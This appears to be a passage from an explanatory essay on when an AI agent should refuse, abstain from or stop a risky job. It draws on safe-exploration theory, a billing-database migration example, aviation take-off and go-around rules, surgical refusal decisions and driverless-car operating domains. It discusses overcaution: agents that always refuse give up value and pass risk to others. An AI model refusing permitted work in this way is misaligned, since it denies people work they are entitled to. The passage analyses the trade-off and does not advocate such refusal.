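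The guarantee is also slow to take effect. If n numbers describe each situation, the bounds on regret and questions per step shrink roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)). Halving them takes about 16 times as many steps when n is 1, and about 4 million times as many when n is 10. The agent must also measure the similarity of situations perfectly, which amounts to a perfect OOD detector. The CoinRun agents that ran past the moved coin had nothing close to such a detector.

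The guarantee is only as good as the mentor. Without a mentor who is almost always safe, Plaut and colleagues write, "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether." For the billing company, the mentor might be the engineer who built the old database. If that engineer has left and nobody else understands the codes, the theorem gives no reason to let the agent in.

A newer design requires less of the mentor, who has to know a safe action but doesn't have to recognise every dangerous one. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that earns between 0 and 1 at each step but believes that a huge loss is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it sees little to gain from a novel plan and a lot to lose. Whenever its predicted value drops below a threshold, a mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent, acting on its own, never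 triggers a simple kind of unprecedented event before a mentor has done so. The agent is a mathematical ideal that no computer could run exactly. They also state that no agent can guarantee safety by itself in a fully general environment.

### Learning without a mentor

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that can't ask for help. In each round it sees a new case and either abstains, which always scores 0, or commits to the policy it learned in training. Committing can score at most 1, but the loss has no limit. If the agent abstains, it doesn't find out what committing would have scored.

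They replace the mentor with three assumptions:

- Committing has a positive score on a perfectly familiar case.
- The score changes only gradually as cases become less familiar, so there are no sudden cliffs.
- The cases are independent draws from the same source.

The agent draws a boundary around the familiar case and abstains on everything outside it. It divides the area inside into small regions and commits in each one until the results show that this does harm. Mistakes inside the boundary may be bad, but the agent can make up for them over the rest of the run. Its average regret then shrinks towards zero as the planned number of rounds grows.

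The radius of the safe region is the natural logarithm of the number of rounds the agent expects to operate, so it grows very slowly, from about 6.9 for a thousand rounds to 13.8 for a million. The agent sets this radius in advance and doesn't extend it as it gains experience. A longer run justifies a wider boundary because it leaves more time to make up for a mistake.

Liaw and Plaut also prove that caution fails when every case is far from familiar. Suppose every case is at distance T from anything familiar, where T is the number of rounds. Committing might score 1 every time, or it might score 1 − LT, where L is how fast the score can fall with distance. The agent could find out which is true with a single attempt, but that attempt could lose more than all the other rounds could gain. They conclude that the agent must abstain every time, which amounts to refusing the environment.

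Always abstaining protects the agent, but if committing would have been safe, the agent gives up a payoff of 1 in every round and never learns that it was safe. Plaut writes, "if we only abstain, we'll never learn anything." A company that always refuses to let agents access its old databases will know no more about the danger after 20 refusals than it did after the first.

The theorem is too pessimistic about this in one way, because people can often learn about an environment without committing to it. A hospital can run a model silently beside its radiologists, and a company can try an agent on a copy of the environment. But the theorem is too optimistic for the billing job, because the 200 commands all act on the same records and so aren't independent cases. A company that will migrate only once also has no later jobs to make up for a disaster.

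### When doing nothing does harm

Liaw and Plaut can score every abstention at 0 because they assume a safe fallback. Suppose, though, that the old billing database runs on a failing disk and nobody else can do the work in time. If the agent refuses, there is a 5% chance that the disk will fail and the company will lose its records, so refusing has an expected loss of 500.

The table assumes, as before, that the checks usually remove 95% of the risk but have a 10% chance of catching nothing.

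| Cost of refusing | Refuse | Enter without looking | Look first, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −40 | 40 |
| 40 | −40 | −40 | 36 |
| 500 | −500 | −40 | −10 |
| 1,000 | −1,000 | −40 | −45 |

If refusing loses 500, doing so straight away is by far the worst choice, but looking first is still worthwhile. If the agent finds that the checks don't work, it should refuse, because entering would then have a net value of −852, which is worse than losing 500. If the disk has a 10% chance of failing, refusing loses 1,000, so the agent should enter regardless of what it finds, and looking first is a waste.

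Refusing may also pass the danger on to someone else. If a tired employee does the migration by hand, with a 2% chance of disaster and 50 in wages, the expected value is −150. The agent would have done better by entering the environment, even without inspecting it first. The losses from false refusals also add up when a system turns down many sound jobs.

Let R be the cost of refusing, P the chance of disaster before the agent finishes or leaves, e the chance that it leaves midway, and X the exit cost, including any harm from the unfinished job. The agent should enter if:

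(1 − e)V + R > D × P + e × X

When the agent is sure to finish, this simplifies to P < (V + R)/D. In the original billing job, the chance of disaster must be below 1%, or below 6% if refusing costs 500.

A similar rule applies to a look that reveals whether the checks work. Let b be the chance that the checks catch nothing, P₁ the chance of disaster if they work, and P₀ the chance of disaster if they don't. If the agent would otherwise refuse, the look is worth up to (1 − b)(V + R − D × P₁). If it would otherwise enter, the look is worth up to b(D × P₀ − V − R).

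The company can probably estimate the value of the job and the cost of refusing fairly well. Estimating b will be much harder, because b is the chance that the company's checks fail in a way nobody has noticed. The agent should stay out if refusing costs little and neither inspecting the environment nor running a trial on a copy could narrow the estimate of b. If refusing costs 1,000, the agent should enter even if the checks are certain to fail.

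## The point after which stopping is more dangerous: take-off and landing

The billing company can only guess how much harm it would do to stop its migration halfway. For a take-off, engineers can calculate how the danger of stopping changes from second to second. As an aircraft speeds up along the runway, it needs more room to stop and has less runway left. The crew can still stop on the runway below V1, the take-off decision speed, but above it they should normally continue the take-off, even if an engine has failed.

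### How engineers set V1

The eCFR's *Abbreviations and symbols*, part of the American regulations, defines V1 as the highest speed during take-off at which the pilot can begin braking and still stop within the calculated distance. It is also the lowest speed at which the pilot can continue the take-off after the critical engine fails and still reach the required height, 35 feet over a dry runway, within the take-off distance.

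Extra weight lowers the highest speed from which an aircraft can stop on the runway and raises the lowest speed at which it can still take off after an engine failure. Suppose an aircraft can stop from any speed up to 145 knots and can take off with a failed engine at any speed above 130. If an engine fails between 130 and 145 knots, the crew can safely do either. With more cargo, the highest stopping speed might fall to 135 knots and the lowest take-off speed might rise to 140. If an engine then failed at 137 knots, the crew could neither stop nor take off safely.

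At some weight in between, the two speeds are equal. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls this weight the balanced field limit, and it is the most the runway's length allows. A crew with a heavier aircraft has to unload something or find a longer runway. The limit therefore rules out any take-off where, for a stretch, the crew could neither stop nor fly.

When manufacturers certify an aircraft, they calculate V1 for different weights, wing settings, temperatures and airfield heights, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. This gives the crew a number before the run begins, because there would be no time to calculate one later. A heavy jet near V1 covers 200 to 300 feet every second, so two seconds of hesitation use 400 to 600 feet of runway.

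The FAA considers "decision speed" a misleading name for V1, because a pilot who starts deciding at that speed will brake too late. Under the certification rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), V1 must allow for the speed the aircraft gains between the engine failure and the pilot's first action. The FAA's calculations put this delay at one second or more. They also add time for the crew to apply the brakes and close the throttles, but no time for deciding whether to stop.

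The FAA advises crews not to stop after V1, however much runway seems to remain, unless they have reason to conclude that the aircraft is unsafe or unable to fly. One example would be a twin-engined jet that hits a flock of birds and loses thrust in both engines. The pilots' group OPSGROUP cites a 2017 accident involving an MD-83 airliner as a case where stopping above V1 was right.

### Crews that stopped too late

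In 1989 the FAA and the aviation industry set up a joint taskforce on rejected take-offs, which led to the *Takeoff Safety Training Aid*. Its pilot guide covers the roughly 430 million take-offs that Western-built jets had made by the end of 2003. Nobody has a complete count of how many were rejected, but the FAA estimates 1 in 3,000, or about 143,000. In 97 of these, the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. The FAA classes 57 of the overruns as accidents, which killed more than 400 people.

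The risk of rejecting a take-off depended mostly on speed. In over three quarters of cases, pilots began rejecting the take-off at 80 knots or less, and these rejections almost never caused an accident. Only about 2%, or roughly 2,900, began above 120 knots. If nearly all the overruns came from this group, about 1 in 30 of these high-speed rejections ended off the runway.

In 55% of the overruns, the crew began to stop after V1. One crew rejected the take-off because a cockpit window had opened at four knots above V1. The aircraft hit a blast fence and caught fire. Another crew felt a vibration at 120 knots, and the captain began to stop four to eight seconds later, just after V1. Two tyres had failed. The aircraft left the runway at 35 knots and was destroyed, coming to rest with its nose in a swamp.

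Only about a fifth of the overruns began with an engine failure or warning. The FAA judges that in about 52% of the overruns the aircraft could have taken off and landed safely, though it accepts that nobody can be certain of this afterwards. It found virtually no passenger or cargo flight in which the crew chose to continue the take-off and the aircraft then couldn't fly. Public records rarely include flights that take off with a burst tyre and land normally, so the published cases probably understate how often continuing is safe. The counts are more than 20 years old, and the rates may have changed.

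### Decisions before the flight

Refusing to fly before the aircraft moves usually causes only delay and expense, but pilots often feel pressure to avoid both. In *Risk Perception*, Orasanu, Fischer and Davison (2002) surveyed pilots at a large American airline. Physical safety accounted for 79% of the answers about what risk meant to them, but in their daily decisions the pilots more often dealt with risks to schedules, costs and their own careers. Limits set in advance protect physical safety, which is at risk less often but matters more.

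Weather minimums are the lowest visibility and cloud height at which a crew may take off, land or fly by sight. Each has its own minimum, which prevents a pilot from judging the weather as a whole and letting good visibility make up for low cloud.

The minimum equipment list does a similar job for faults. It names the equipment that may be out of order, for how long and under what restrictions. If something the aircraft needs for safe flight is broken and isn't on the list, the aircraft stays on the ground. With a broken weather radar, for example, an airline might be allowed to fly only where forecasters expect no thunderstorms. This is a partial refusal, like letting the billing agent only read the old database. With the list, the crew doesn't have to debate before departure whether the radar matters.

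Legal minimums are the same for pilots of all abilities, so many pilots set stricter personal minimums. A newly qualified pilot might decide at home to fly only with at least five miles of visibility, where the law requires three. The pilot is ruling out flights that may be beyond their competence, and does so before there is a destination to reach.

### Unstable approaches

Crews can abandon a landing by climbing away and trying again, which they call a go-around. Airlines use stabilised-approach criteria to decide when crews should do this. By a set height, the aircraft must be on the right path, at the right speed and rate of descent, with its wheels and flaps in position for landing. The Flight Safety Foundation's older guidance, from 2000, sets this height at 1,000 feet in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather. Most airlines require a go-around if the aircraft fails to meet even one of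 the criteria once it is below that height. Crews can still go around after touchdown until they turn on reverse thrust, so the point of no return in a landing is on the runway.

Crews hardly ever follow this rule. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report for the Foundation, report that about 3% of unstable approaches end in a go-around. Between 3.5% and 4% of all approaches are unstable, so of every 1,000 approaches, 35 to 40 are unstable and crews abandon about one of those.

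Blajev and Curtis estimate that go-arounds could have prevented 54% of all accidents, which may be too high. They use a figure of 83% for the share of runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway, that go-arounds could have prevented, but multiply it by the share of accidents that happen during any kind of approach or landing. Excursions made up about a third of all accidents, so if the 83% applies only to them, go-arounds could have prevented closer to 27% of all accidents, which would still be a large benefit from one decision.

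To find out why crews continue, the project surveyed 2,340 pilots. It randomly assigned those who had experienced both a go-around and an unstable landing in the past five years to recall one or the other. On a six-point scale, the landing group rated the approach's risk at 2.36, compared with 4.20 for the go-around group. The landing group was also much less likely to remember anyone in the cockpit prompting a go-around. Across the whole survey, 13% of pilots recalling a landing remembered such a prompt, compared with 56% of those recalling a go-around.

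Part of the gap in perceived risk probably reflected a real difference in risk, since the go-arounds involved more wind shear and more wet or icy runways. But many pilots who had landed thought, looking back, that they shouldn't have. Fear of punishment for going around explains little, because no more than 7% in any group said their company reprimanded pilots for it. Fewer than half of those who had landed said their company reprimanded pilots for continuing.

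Blajev and Curtis conclude that pilots see little danger and find the criteria unrealistic, while managers rarely enforce them. Most of the unstable landings turned out normally, which makes the next one seem acceptable. Blajev and Curtis call this the normalization of deviance. A couple of airlines told them that their crews complied with the criteria nearly 100% of the time, so it can be avoided.

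Going around has its own dangers. About one in ten go-around reports records a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits or running short of fuel. Lack of practice is one likely reason, since a long-haul pilot may go around only once every two or three years. Here too, delay makes leaving more dangerous, judging by a review of 64 go-arounds that Blajev and Curtis also describe. The crew had delayed the decision in 39% of the high-risk cases but only 8% of the moderate-risk ones, though the cases came from published investigations and were not a random sample.

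If crews abandoned every unstable approach, go-arounds would rise from between one and three per 1,000 approaches to roughly 40. If one in ten were still hazardous, there would be about four hazardous go-arounds per 1,000 approaches, although more practice might reduce the share. Blajev and Curtis therefore want criteria that don't require a go-around when continuing the approach carries very little risk. For example, an airline that normally requires touchdown within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway could allow ten seconds on a long, dry runway, provided the whole crew agrees before the descent.

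They also want the pilot who isn't making the decision to call "unstable" at 500 feet and every 100 feet below that, then "go-around" if nothing has improved by a set point. An automatic alert may work even better, because it doesn't depend on a junior pilot's willingness to challenge a captain.

### Pressing on into bad weather

Orasanu and her co-authors describe a plan-continuation error as a decision to continue the original plan despite signs that conditions have changed. In a set of airline accidents that American investigators analysed in 1994, about three quarters of the crews' tactical decision errors were of this kind.

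Wiegmann and Goh (2000), in *Visual Flight Rules (VFR) Flight into Adverse Weather*, produced the error in a simulator. Thirty-two pilots and student pilots at the University of Illinois, none of whom had a licence to fly by instruments alone, each flew for about an hour. After 45 minutes, visibility dropped from five miles to two and the cloud base from 5,000 feet to 1,500, which was below the legal minimum for flying by sight. The pilots had five minutes to turn away, but 22 of the 32 carried on.

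The pilots who carried on overestimated the visibility by 1.4 miles on average, while those who turned away had no average error. The first group therefore thought they could see about 3.4 miles, just over the usual American minimum of three, so many of them may have believed they were obeying the rule. A personal minimum of four miles would have made the average pilot in this group turn back, even with the wrong estimate. They also rated their own skill slightly higher than the others rated theirs, although the two groups had similar experience. However, the pilots gave their visibility estimates after the flight, so some may have been justifying what they had done. The flight was also simulated, so continuing put nobody's life at risk.

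Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare (2002), in *The Role of Situation Assessment and Flight Experience in Pilots' Decisions*, found that pilots who met bad weather early in a flight flew on for longer, and were more optimistic about the weather, than those who met it late. This counts against the explanation that pilots press on because they don't want to waste the effort they have already put in, since that would lead those who met it late to go further. More experienced pilots turned away sooner.

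*Effects of distance flown on pilot decision making in continued flight* (2024) suggests the opposite about both distance and experience. In the experiment, 36 licensed pilots each flew two simulated trips and broke the visual flight rules on 42% of the trips. In a scenario with worsening coastal weather, those who had flown further were more likely to continue. The pilots who continued also tended to be better qualified. Misjudging the weather and wanting to finish may both lead pilots to continue, and experience doesn't seem to protect reliably against either.

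*General aviation pilot behaviours in the face of adverse weather* (Batt and O'Hare, 2005) compared 491 Australian accidents and incidents. In 280 of them, a pilot flying by sight had entered cloud or similar conditions. Of those with a known location, 27.6% happened in the last fifth of the planned distance, compared with the 20% expected if they had been evenly spread. Pilots who avoided the weather by means such as turning back tended to act much earlier, with 30.6% of those cases in the first fifth.

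Another 60 pilots made precautionary landings, mostly late in the flight. One was flying with his wife and two children when a cold front arrived early. He turned back, chose a field and flew low over it to check for obstacles, but long grass hid a ditch. The aircraft overturned and he broke his arm.

Precautionary landings damaged the aircraft in 28.8% of cases, compared with 17.4% for flights into cloud. But only one of the 60 landings caused a serious injury, while about 12% of the flights into cloud were fatal. A pilot who considered only the chance of damage would continue into cloud, the deadlier option. Stopping late was still worthwhile, but it did more harm than stopping early would have.

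### What other systems can copy

The weight limit on take-offs suggests a test for any job with a point of no return. Before starting, someone should look for a stage at which the system could neither stop nor finish safely, and refuse the job if that stage can't be removed. In the billing migration, that stage might begin when the new database takes its first live payment and end when the two sets of records match. Keeping the old database complete and ready to take over would let the company stop safely during that period, as a longer runway would for an aircraft.

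Limits also work best when someone sets them in advance and defines them by facts that can be checked. The company could require the agent to stop before the switch to live payments if the customers' balances differ by even a cent. The company should also rehearse backing out, since a crew that rarely goes around is more likely to do it badly. Pilots can ignore a go-around rule, but a separate program can withdraw the agent's credentials when the balances don't match, whatever the agent concludes about the risk.

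The precision of V1 is much harder to copy. It depends on test flights for each type of aircraft and on conditions that crews can measure, such as weight and temperature. Aviation also has enough flights to reveal rare dangers. To be 95% confident that a job ends in disaster less than once in 1,000 times, a company would need about 3,000 similar jobs in a row without one. Airlines complete that many take-offs in about an hour and a half, based on the FAA guide's figure of 18 million a year.

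Other systems should not assume that carrying on is safer once they pass the point of no return. Crews can assume this because manufacturers have shown that the aircraft can climb away with a failed engine, and because the records contain almost no cases in which a crew chose to fly and couldn't. Nobody has comparable evidence about an agent that loses track of the records at call 120, so finishing may be more dangerous than stopping, even if stopping is dangerous by then.

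## Not operating, and doing less during an operation

A surgeon can refuse the whole job by not operating, or can begin and then do less than planned. Surgeons have no marker as exact as V1 for when stopping becomes more dangerous than carrying on. Refusing is also riskier in surgery than before take-off, because a parked aircraft is safe while a patient with a hole in the bowel gets worse as the surgeons wait.

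### Different decisions about the same patient

In *Surgeon Perception of Risk and Benefit in the Decision to Operate* (2016), Sacks and colleagues gave a national sample of 767 surgeons four written cases in which the best treatment was uncertain: a bowel with a poor blood supply, bleeding in the gut, a blocked bowel and appendicitis. Between 49% and 85% of the surgeons chose to operate, depending on the case. For the same patient, their estimates of the chance of serious complications and of the chance of recovery each ranged from 4% or less to 100%.

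Surgeons who thought the operation very risky were about 30 percentage points less likely to operate than those who thought it fairly safe. Those who thought not operating very risky were about 33 points more likely to operate than those who thought it fairly safe. But these perceptions explained only 39% of the variation in decisions, so surgeons who agreed on all the odds might still disagree about what to do. The surgeons were reading about patients and couldn't examine them, which may have widened the range of estimates.

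Disagreement about benefits can matter more than disagreement about harm. In *Substantial Variation in Decision Making to Perform Subacromial Decompression Surgery*, shoulder surgeons who would operate typically expected a 70–79% chance of benefit, while those who would not operate expected 15–29% for the same patients. The two groups differed much less about the chance of harm.

A risk calculator predicts complications from a patient's records. ECRI's *Use of a Risk Calculator Could Improve Judgment of Operative Risk* (2016) describes an experiment in which 395 surgeons saw a calculator's figures and 384 did not. The surgeons who saw the figures judged the risks more accurately and agreed with each other more, but they were no more or less likely to recommend an operation. Surgeons interviewed for *A Qualitative Study on Surgeon Perceptions of Risk Calculators* said they used the figures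 to persuade patients to accept a choice the surgeons had already made. One explained how to use a calculator "to stack the deck against surgery". A score seems to change little unless the hospital also decides in advance what must happen when the score is high.

### The Surgical Pause

Frail patients have little capacity to recover from physical stress, and choosing a minor operation doesn't fully protect them. *Association of Preoperative Patient Frailty and Operative Stress With Postoperative Mortality* found that about 10% of very frail patients died within 30 days of even the least stressful procedures. After moderately stressful ones, 19% died within 30 days and 43% within 180 days. This is a good reason to assess the patient before discussing how to operate.

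In July 2011, a veterans' hospital in Omaha began doing this for every planned operation. Staff asked 14 questions, which took under two minutes for most patients, and nobody could schedule an operation without the resulting frailty score. If the score was 21 or more, the chief of surgery or a deputy reviewed the case beforehand. The reviewer might warn the surgeon and anaesthetist, change the plan for care after the operation, or suggest that a palliative care specialist ask what the patient hoped to gain.

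*Association of a Frailty Screening Initiative With Postoperative Survival* (Hall, Arya and colleagues, 2017) compared 5,275 patients who had surgery before the initiative with 3,878 who had surgery after it.

| Patients who died | Within 30 days | Within 180 days | Within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frail, before | 12.2% | 23.9% | 34.5% |
| Frail, after | 3.8% | 7.7% | 11.7% |
| Not frail, before | 1.2% | 3.5% | 5.0% |
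| Not frail, after | 0.3% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

The programme, now called the Surgical Pause, has since spread to all medical facilities of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, according to MOAA's *VA Recognized for Improving Surgical Care for Frail Veterans*. The American College of Surgeons describes a newer version of the questionnaire that takes 30 seconds and flags 5–10% of patients.

Screening probably didn't cause all of the fall in deaths. The hospital started the programme because deaths had risen in five of the previous seven quarters, and better periods tend to follow unusually bad ones. Deaths within 30 days also fell by about three quarters among patients who were not frail, although nobody reviewed their cases. Hall and colleagues think staff may have taken more care with everyone because they knew the hospital was watching the results. But frail patients improved significantly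 more than the others by 180 days, which suggests that the reviews had some effect.

The frail group may also have changed. It grew from 3.7% of patients to 10.9%, while the average age and the average score on a second frailty index stayed the same. If staff had started recording signs of frailty more thoroughly, healthier patients would have joined the frail group and lowered its death rate without anyone living longer. This can't explain why deaths fell across the whole hospital, but it may exaggerate the benefit to frail patients.

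The study also leaves out patients who decided against surgery after a review. Such omissions can substantially change a study's results. In the Norwegian study *Impact of a Care Pathway for Older Patients Undergoing Emergency Abdominal Surgery*, Aakre, Nedrebø and colleagues (2026) report that deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 22% to 13% after a hospital introduced frailty checks and better care for patients aged 75 or over. But the 13% excludes 12 severely frail patients who received palliative care instead of an operation, all of whom died. Including them raises the figure to 19%. A classifier that rejects its hardest X-rays lowers its error rate in the same way. The comparison is still uneven after this correction, because the 22% excludes any patients the hospital denied surgery in the earlier period.

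A hospital group in Pittsburgh later tried a similar programme, with an alert that surgeons had to answer before they could close a frail patient's record. Among 50,463 patients, the one-year death rate fell from 3.9% to 3.3%. It had been rising by 0.12 percentage points a month and then began to fall slowly. The share of frail patients hardly changed, so this smaller improvement is easier to believe than the one in Omaha.

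The review in the Pause is more like the billing agent's read-only look at the database than a refusal. Hall and colleagues write that the Omaha hospital never used the score to refuse an operation that the surgeon and patient both wanted, and the number of operations stayed about the same.

*Frailty Screening and Multidisciplinary "Surgical Pause" Can Define Who Proceeds to Surgery* (DuCoin, 2026) summarises the outcomes for 388 frail patients reviewed by a committee at one veterans' hospital. The committee sent some to surgery as planned and some to surgery after treatment to improve their health. A third group had a smaller operation or gentler anaesthetic, and a fourth had no surgery. About a third of the patients in the first two groups died within a year, compared with just over half in the other two. Patients in the third group lived for 20 months on average, and those in the fourth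 for 18 months. Doing less may therefore have achieved little more than refusing to operate, though the committee chose the groups and the patients it refused were the frailest.

Only a randomised trial can separate the effect of the reviews from the effect of how patients were chosen. *THE PAUSE TRIAL* (Arya, 2024) describes one at three veterans' hospitals, where surgical specialties adopt the Pause in random order. Staff there worried that they lacked the time and people for it, and that a review board would delay operations. ReachMD's *Home-Based Prehabilitation In Frail Older Surgical Patients* (2026) reports that one kind of preparation, coached exercise at home before surgery, reduced neither disability nor complications in a separate trial of 847 frail patients.

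### Emergency patients who have no operation

In an emergency, there is little time for a review, and refusing to operate is often fatal. Surgeons treat a perforated bowel, or one that has lost its blood supply, with a laparotomy (opening the abdomen). The first British audit of patients who needed this operation but didn't have it covered 943 people in 91 hospitals. Loh, Price and colleagues (2026) report in *2026 Patient Report of the National Emergency Laparotomy Audit* that 80.2% died within 30 days. The usual risk score had given typical patients in the group a 41% chance of dying if they had surgery.

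Operating would not necessarily have halved the deaths, because a surgeon at the bedside can see problems that the score leaves out. The hospitals gave several reasons for most decisions, including multiple illnesses in 67% of cases and frailty in 57%. About 12% of the patients had a condition that surgeons considered inoperable, and 10% had declined surgery. Some patients preferred a comfortable death to weeks in intensive care, and for them death within 30 days doesn't mean the decision was wrong.

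The comparison with patients who had surgery is even less fair. Only 8.1% of them died within 30 days, according to the National Emergency Laparotomy Audit, but most had been much healthier. *Beyond high-risk* (2023) offers a closer comparison because it covers patients who had surgery despite a predicted risk of death of at least 50%. After 90 days, 43% of those with a predicted risk of 50–59% were alive, as were 17% of those with a risk of 80% or more. Among the patients in the audit who had no operation, 13% were alive after 90 days, although their predicted risk was mostly lower. This suggests surgery would have saved some of them, unless the surgeons' reasons for refusing explain the whole difference.

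*A prospective cohort study characterising patients declined emergency laparotomy* (McIlveen, Wright and colleagues, 2020) covers 314 patients at one Scottish hospital. Of these, 100 had no operation, and 63 of those died within a month. If all 100 had had surgery, one risk model predicted 40 deaths and another predicted 30. Senior surgeons took part in 66% of the decisions not to operate and 83% of the decisions to operate, and staff recorded no reason for 16 of the refusals. The refusals were also quicker and relied less often on a scan or a formal risk assessment. Some of these patients were obviously dying and needed no long discussion, but a refusal that leads to death deserves at least as much scrutiny as an operation. Six years later, 27.7% of patients in the national audit still had no recorded risk assessment before the decision.

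The death rate also depends on which patients researchers count. *Operative and non-operative management for intestinal emergencies* included everyone at one centre with a condition that might need bowel surgery. Of those who had no operation, only 22% died within 30 days, probably because many could recover without one. Among those with worse vital signs on arrival, 50% died.

Comparing hospitals that operate more readily with those that operate less readily is one way around the problem of selection, because a patient's choice of hospital in an emergency usually has little to do with how ill they are. *Effectiveness of emergency surgery for five common acute conditions* made this comparison using records from 175 English hospitals, for conditions such as appendicitis and a blocked bowel. On average, emergency surgery made little difference to how many of the next 90 days patients spent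 alive and out of hospital, but severely frail patients did worse with surgery. These conditions are usually less deadly than a perforated bowel, so the result can't settle how to treat the patients in the audit.

A fixed limit on predicted risk would turn away some patients who would survive surgery and accept others who would die soon after it. If British hospitals had refused every patient with a predicted risk of 50% or more between 2012 and 2020, they would have denied surgery to about 1,850 people who were alive 90 days after it. *Quantitative futility in emergency laparotomy* found that 7,442 patients, or 4%, died within three days of surgery. An older risk score had put about half of them below 50%, so the rule would have allowed their operations. A high score is therefore a better reason to seek a second opinion than to refuse automatically.

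### Operations that surgeons can leave unfinished

Patients with severe bleeding may not survive a long operation. They become cold, and their blood turns acidic and stops clotting properly. Each of these problems makes the others worse. In damage-control surgery, surgeons stop the bleeding, close holes in the bowel to prevent leaks, and cover the abdomen without fully closing it. Intensive care staff then warm the patient and replace lost blood, and the surgeons return a day or two later to finish the repairs.

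*Damage Control* (Rotondo et al., 1993) compared 24 patients treated this way with 22 whose surgeons had tried to finish everything in one operation. A little over half of each group survived. But among patients with a major blood vessel injury and at least two damaged organs, 10 of the 13 who had the shorter operation survived, compared with 1 of the 9 who had the full one. The study was small and not randomized. An open abdomen can also lead to infection, bowel leaks and hernias, so a patient who could survive the full operation is usually better off having it.

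Anthropic's guidance that a surgeon with doubts should decline rather than stop partway doesn't rule out damage control surgery, because the stop is planned. It works because the surgeon leaves the patient in a state that intensive care can sustain, and the whole team has practised what comes next. The surgeon also has to choose it early, before the patient is too cold and has lost too much blood. Stopping the billing migration at call 120 would be comparable only if the old database were still complete and an engineer had rehearsed taking over.

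Gallbladder surgeons may also stop or do less because they can't tell what to cut. They must cut the small duct that drains the gallbladder without injuring the main bile duct nearby. Before cutting, they look for the critical view of safety. They clear the tissue from the triangle between the gallbladder and the liver, free the lower part of the gallbladder, and check that only two structures, the duct and an artery, enter the gallbladder. If inflammation or scarring makes this impossible, they shouldn't guess which structure to cut.

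One way to stop short of the full operation is to remove most of the gallbladder and leave the part closest to the ducts. *Subtotal Cholecystectomy for "Difficult Gallbladders"* (Elshaer et al., 2015) reviewed 1,231 such operations. Bile leaked afterwards in 18% of cases, but only 0.08% of patients, or about one person, had a bile duct injury. Doctors can usually treat a leak with a drain or a stent, whereas a cut bile duct may need major reconstruction. The surgeon accepts that leaks will be common in order to avoid duct injuries, which are rare but can cause lifelong harm.

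Surgeons can also convert from keyhole to open surgery, which lets them see the tissue directly and feel it. However, scarred anatomy may be just as confusing through a larger cut. Many younger surgeons have also done few open gallbladder operations, so they may have little practice with this fallback, just as long-haul pilots may have little practice with go-arounds.

### Checklists

Under the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, a team stops before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the theatre. The team confirms such things as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and the expected blood loss. Most of these checks help the team operate cautiously, but a missing item at either of the first two stops can still lead the team to postpone the operation.

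Haynes and colleagues tested a surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals around the world (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, 2009). The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Urbach and colleagues compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after each hospital adopted a checklist (*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, 2014). The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could have been due to chance, and the complication rate hardly changed.

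Both studies compared results before and after hospitals adopted the checklist, so they share the Omaha study's weakness. The Ontario study was far larger and covered a whole province, where most hospitals made no special effort to train their teams. It can't rule out a fall of up to about 20% in the odds of death, but it makes a repeat of the first study's near-halving very unlikely. The first eight hospitals had more room for improvement, and researchers helped their teams introduce the checklist. A team can also tick every box without checking anything. The checklist probably helps where it changes what people do, but requiring its use doesn't guarantee that change.

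### Software that marks where to cut

Madani and colleagues built an AI system that colours the live picture during keyhole gallbladder surgery to show where cutting is safe. *Artificial intelligence applied to laparoscopic cholecystectomy* describes how they took about ten still images from each of 290 videos. Three expert surgeons marked a "go" zone near the lower edge of the gallbladder and a "no-go" zone deeper in, near the main bile duct, and a fourth reviewed their markings. The system learned to assign each pixel to a zone, so it can follow the tissue's irregular outlines.

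A later test by Protserov and colleagues used 314 operations. According to *Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures*, one model found 82% of the area that experts had marked as safe. But its precision was only 48%, so about half of what it coloured as safe lay outside that area. Not all of the extra tissue was dangerous, since some tissue belongs to neither the safe zone nor the dangerous one, but a surgeon shouldn't treat the colour as permission to cut.

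The test also excluded operations in which the surgeon removed only part of the gallbladder. Those are often the cases where the anatomy was hardest to recognise and a warning would have been most useful. Wu, Tang and colleagues' *Impact of an AI-based laparoscopic cholecystectomy coaching program on the surgical performance* (2024), a randomised trial of AI coaching, also left out difficult cases, those with badly inflamed gallbladders. In that trial, surgeons achieved the critical view 78% of the time with the coaching and 11% without it.

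Newer systems concentrate on the dangerous area. Sonoda, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, trained one on 73 videos to highlight an "alert zone" around the main bile duct, using landmarks from surgical guidelines. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* reports that no controlled study has yet shown that any such system reduces bile duct injuries, and it calls for systems that can abstain when uncertain. If scarring hides the ducts, a system that still colours some tissue as safe may encourage the surgeon to carry on. Showing no safe zone would give the surgeon a reason to remove only part of the gallbladder, or to stop.

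## Fixed limits on where a system may operate: driverless cars

Companies that run driverless cars largely decide in advance when a car should refuse to drive, by fixing the roads, weather and hours in which it may operate. These limits form the car's operational design domain. The California Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars in the state, defines the domain in *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* as the operating conditions under which a system is "specifically designed to function". One car's domain might include city streets in dry weather but exclude freeways and snow.

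A car can still end up outside its domain during a trip, for example when fog comes down. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) describes police sending a driverless truck off the freeway onto a route its maker never planned for. The vehicle may then have to reach a minimal risk condition, which the current rules define as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. An older version, in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, required only a "low-risk operating condition", which a slow-moving car might have satisfied.

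The operational design domain rules out some environments before the trip begins. If the car has to exit an environment it has already entered, it does so by reaching a minimal risk condition, usually by stopping. The risk of stopping depends on where the car is. Stopping beside the kerb in a quiet street carries almost no risk, but stopping in the middle lane of a freeway may be more dangerous than driving on.

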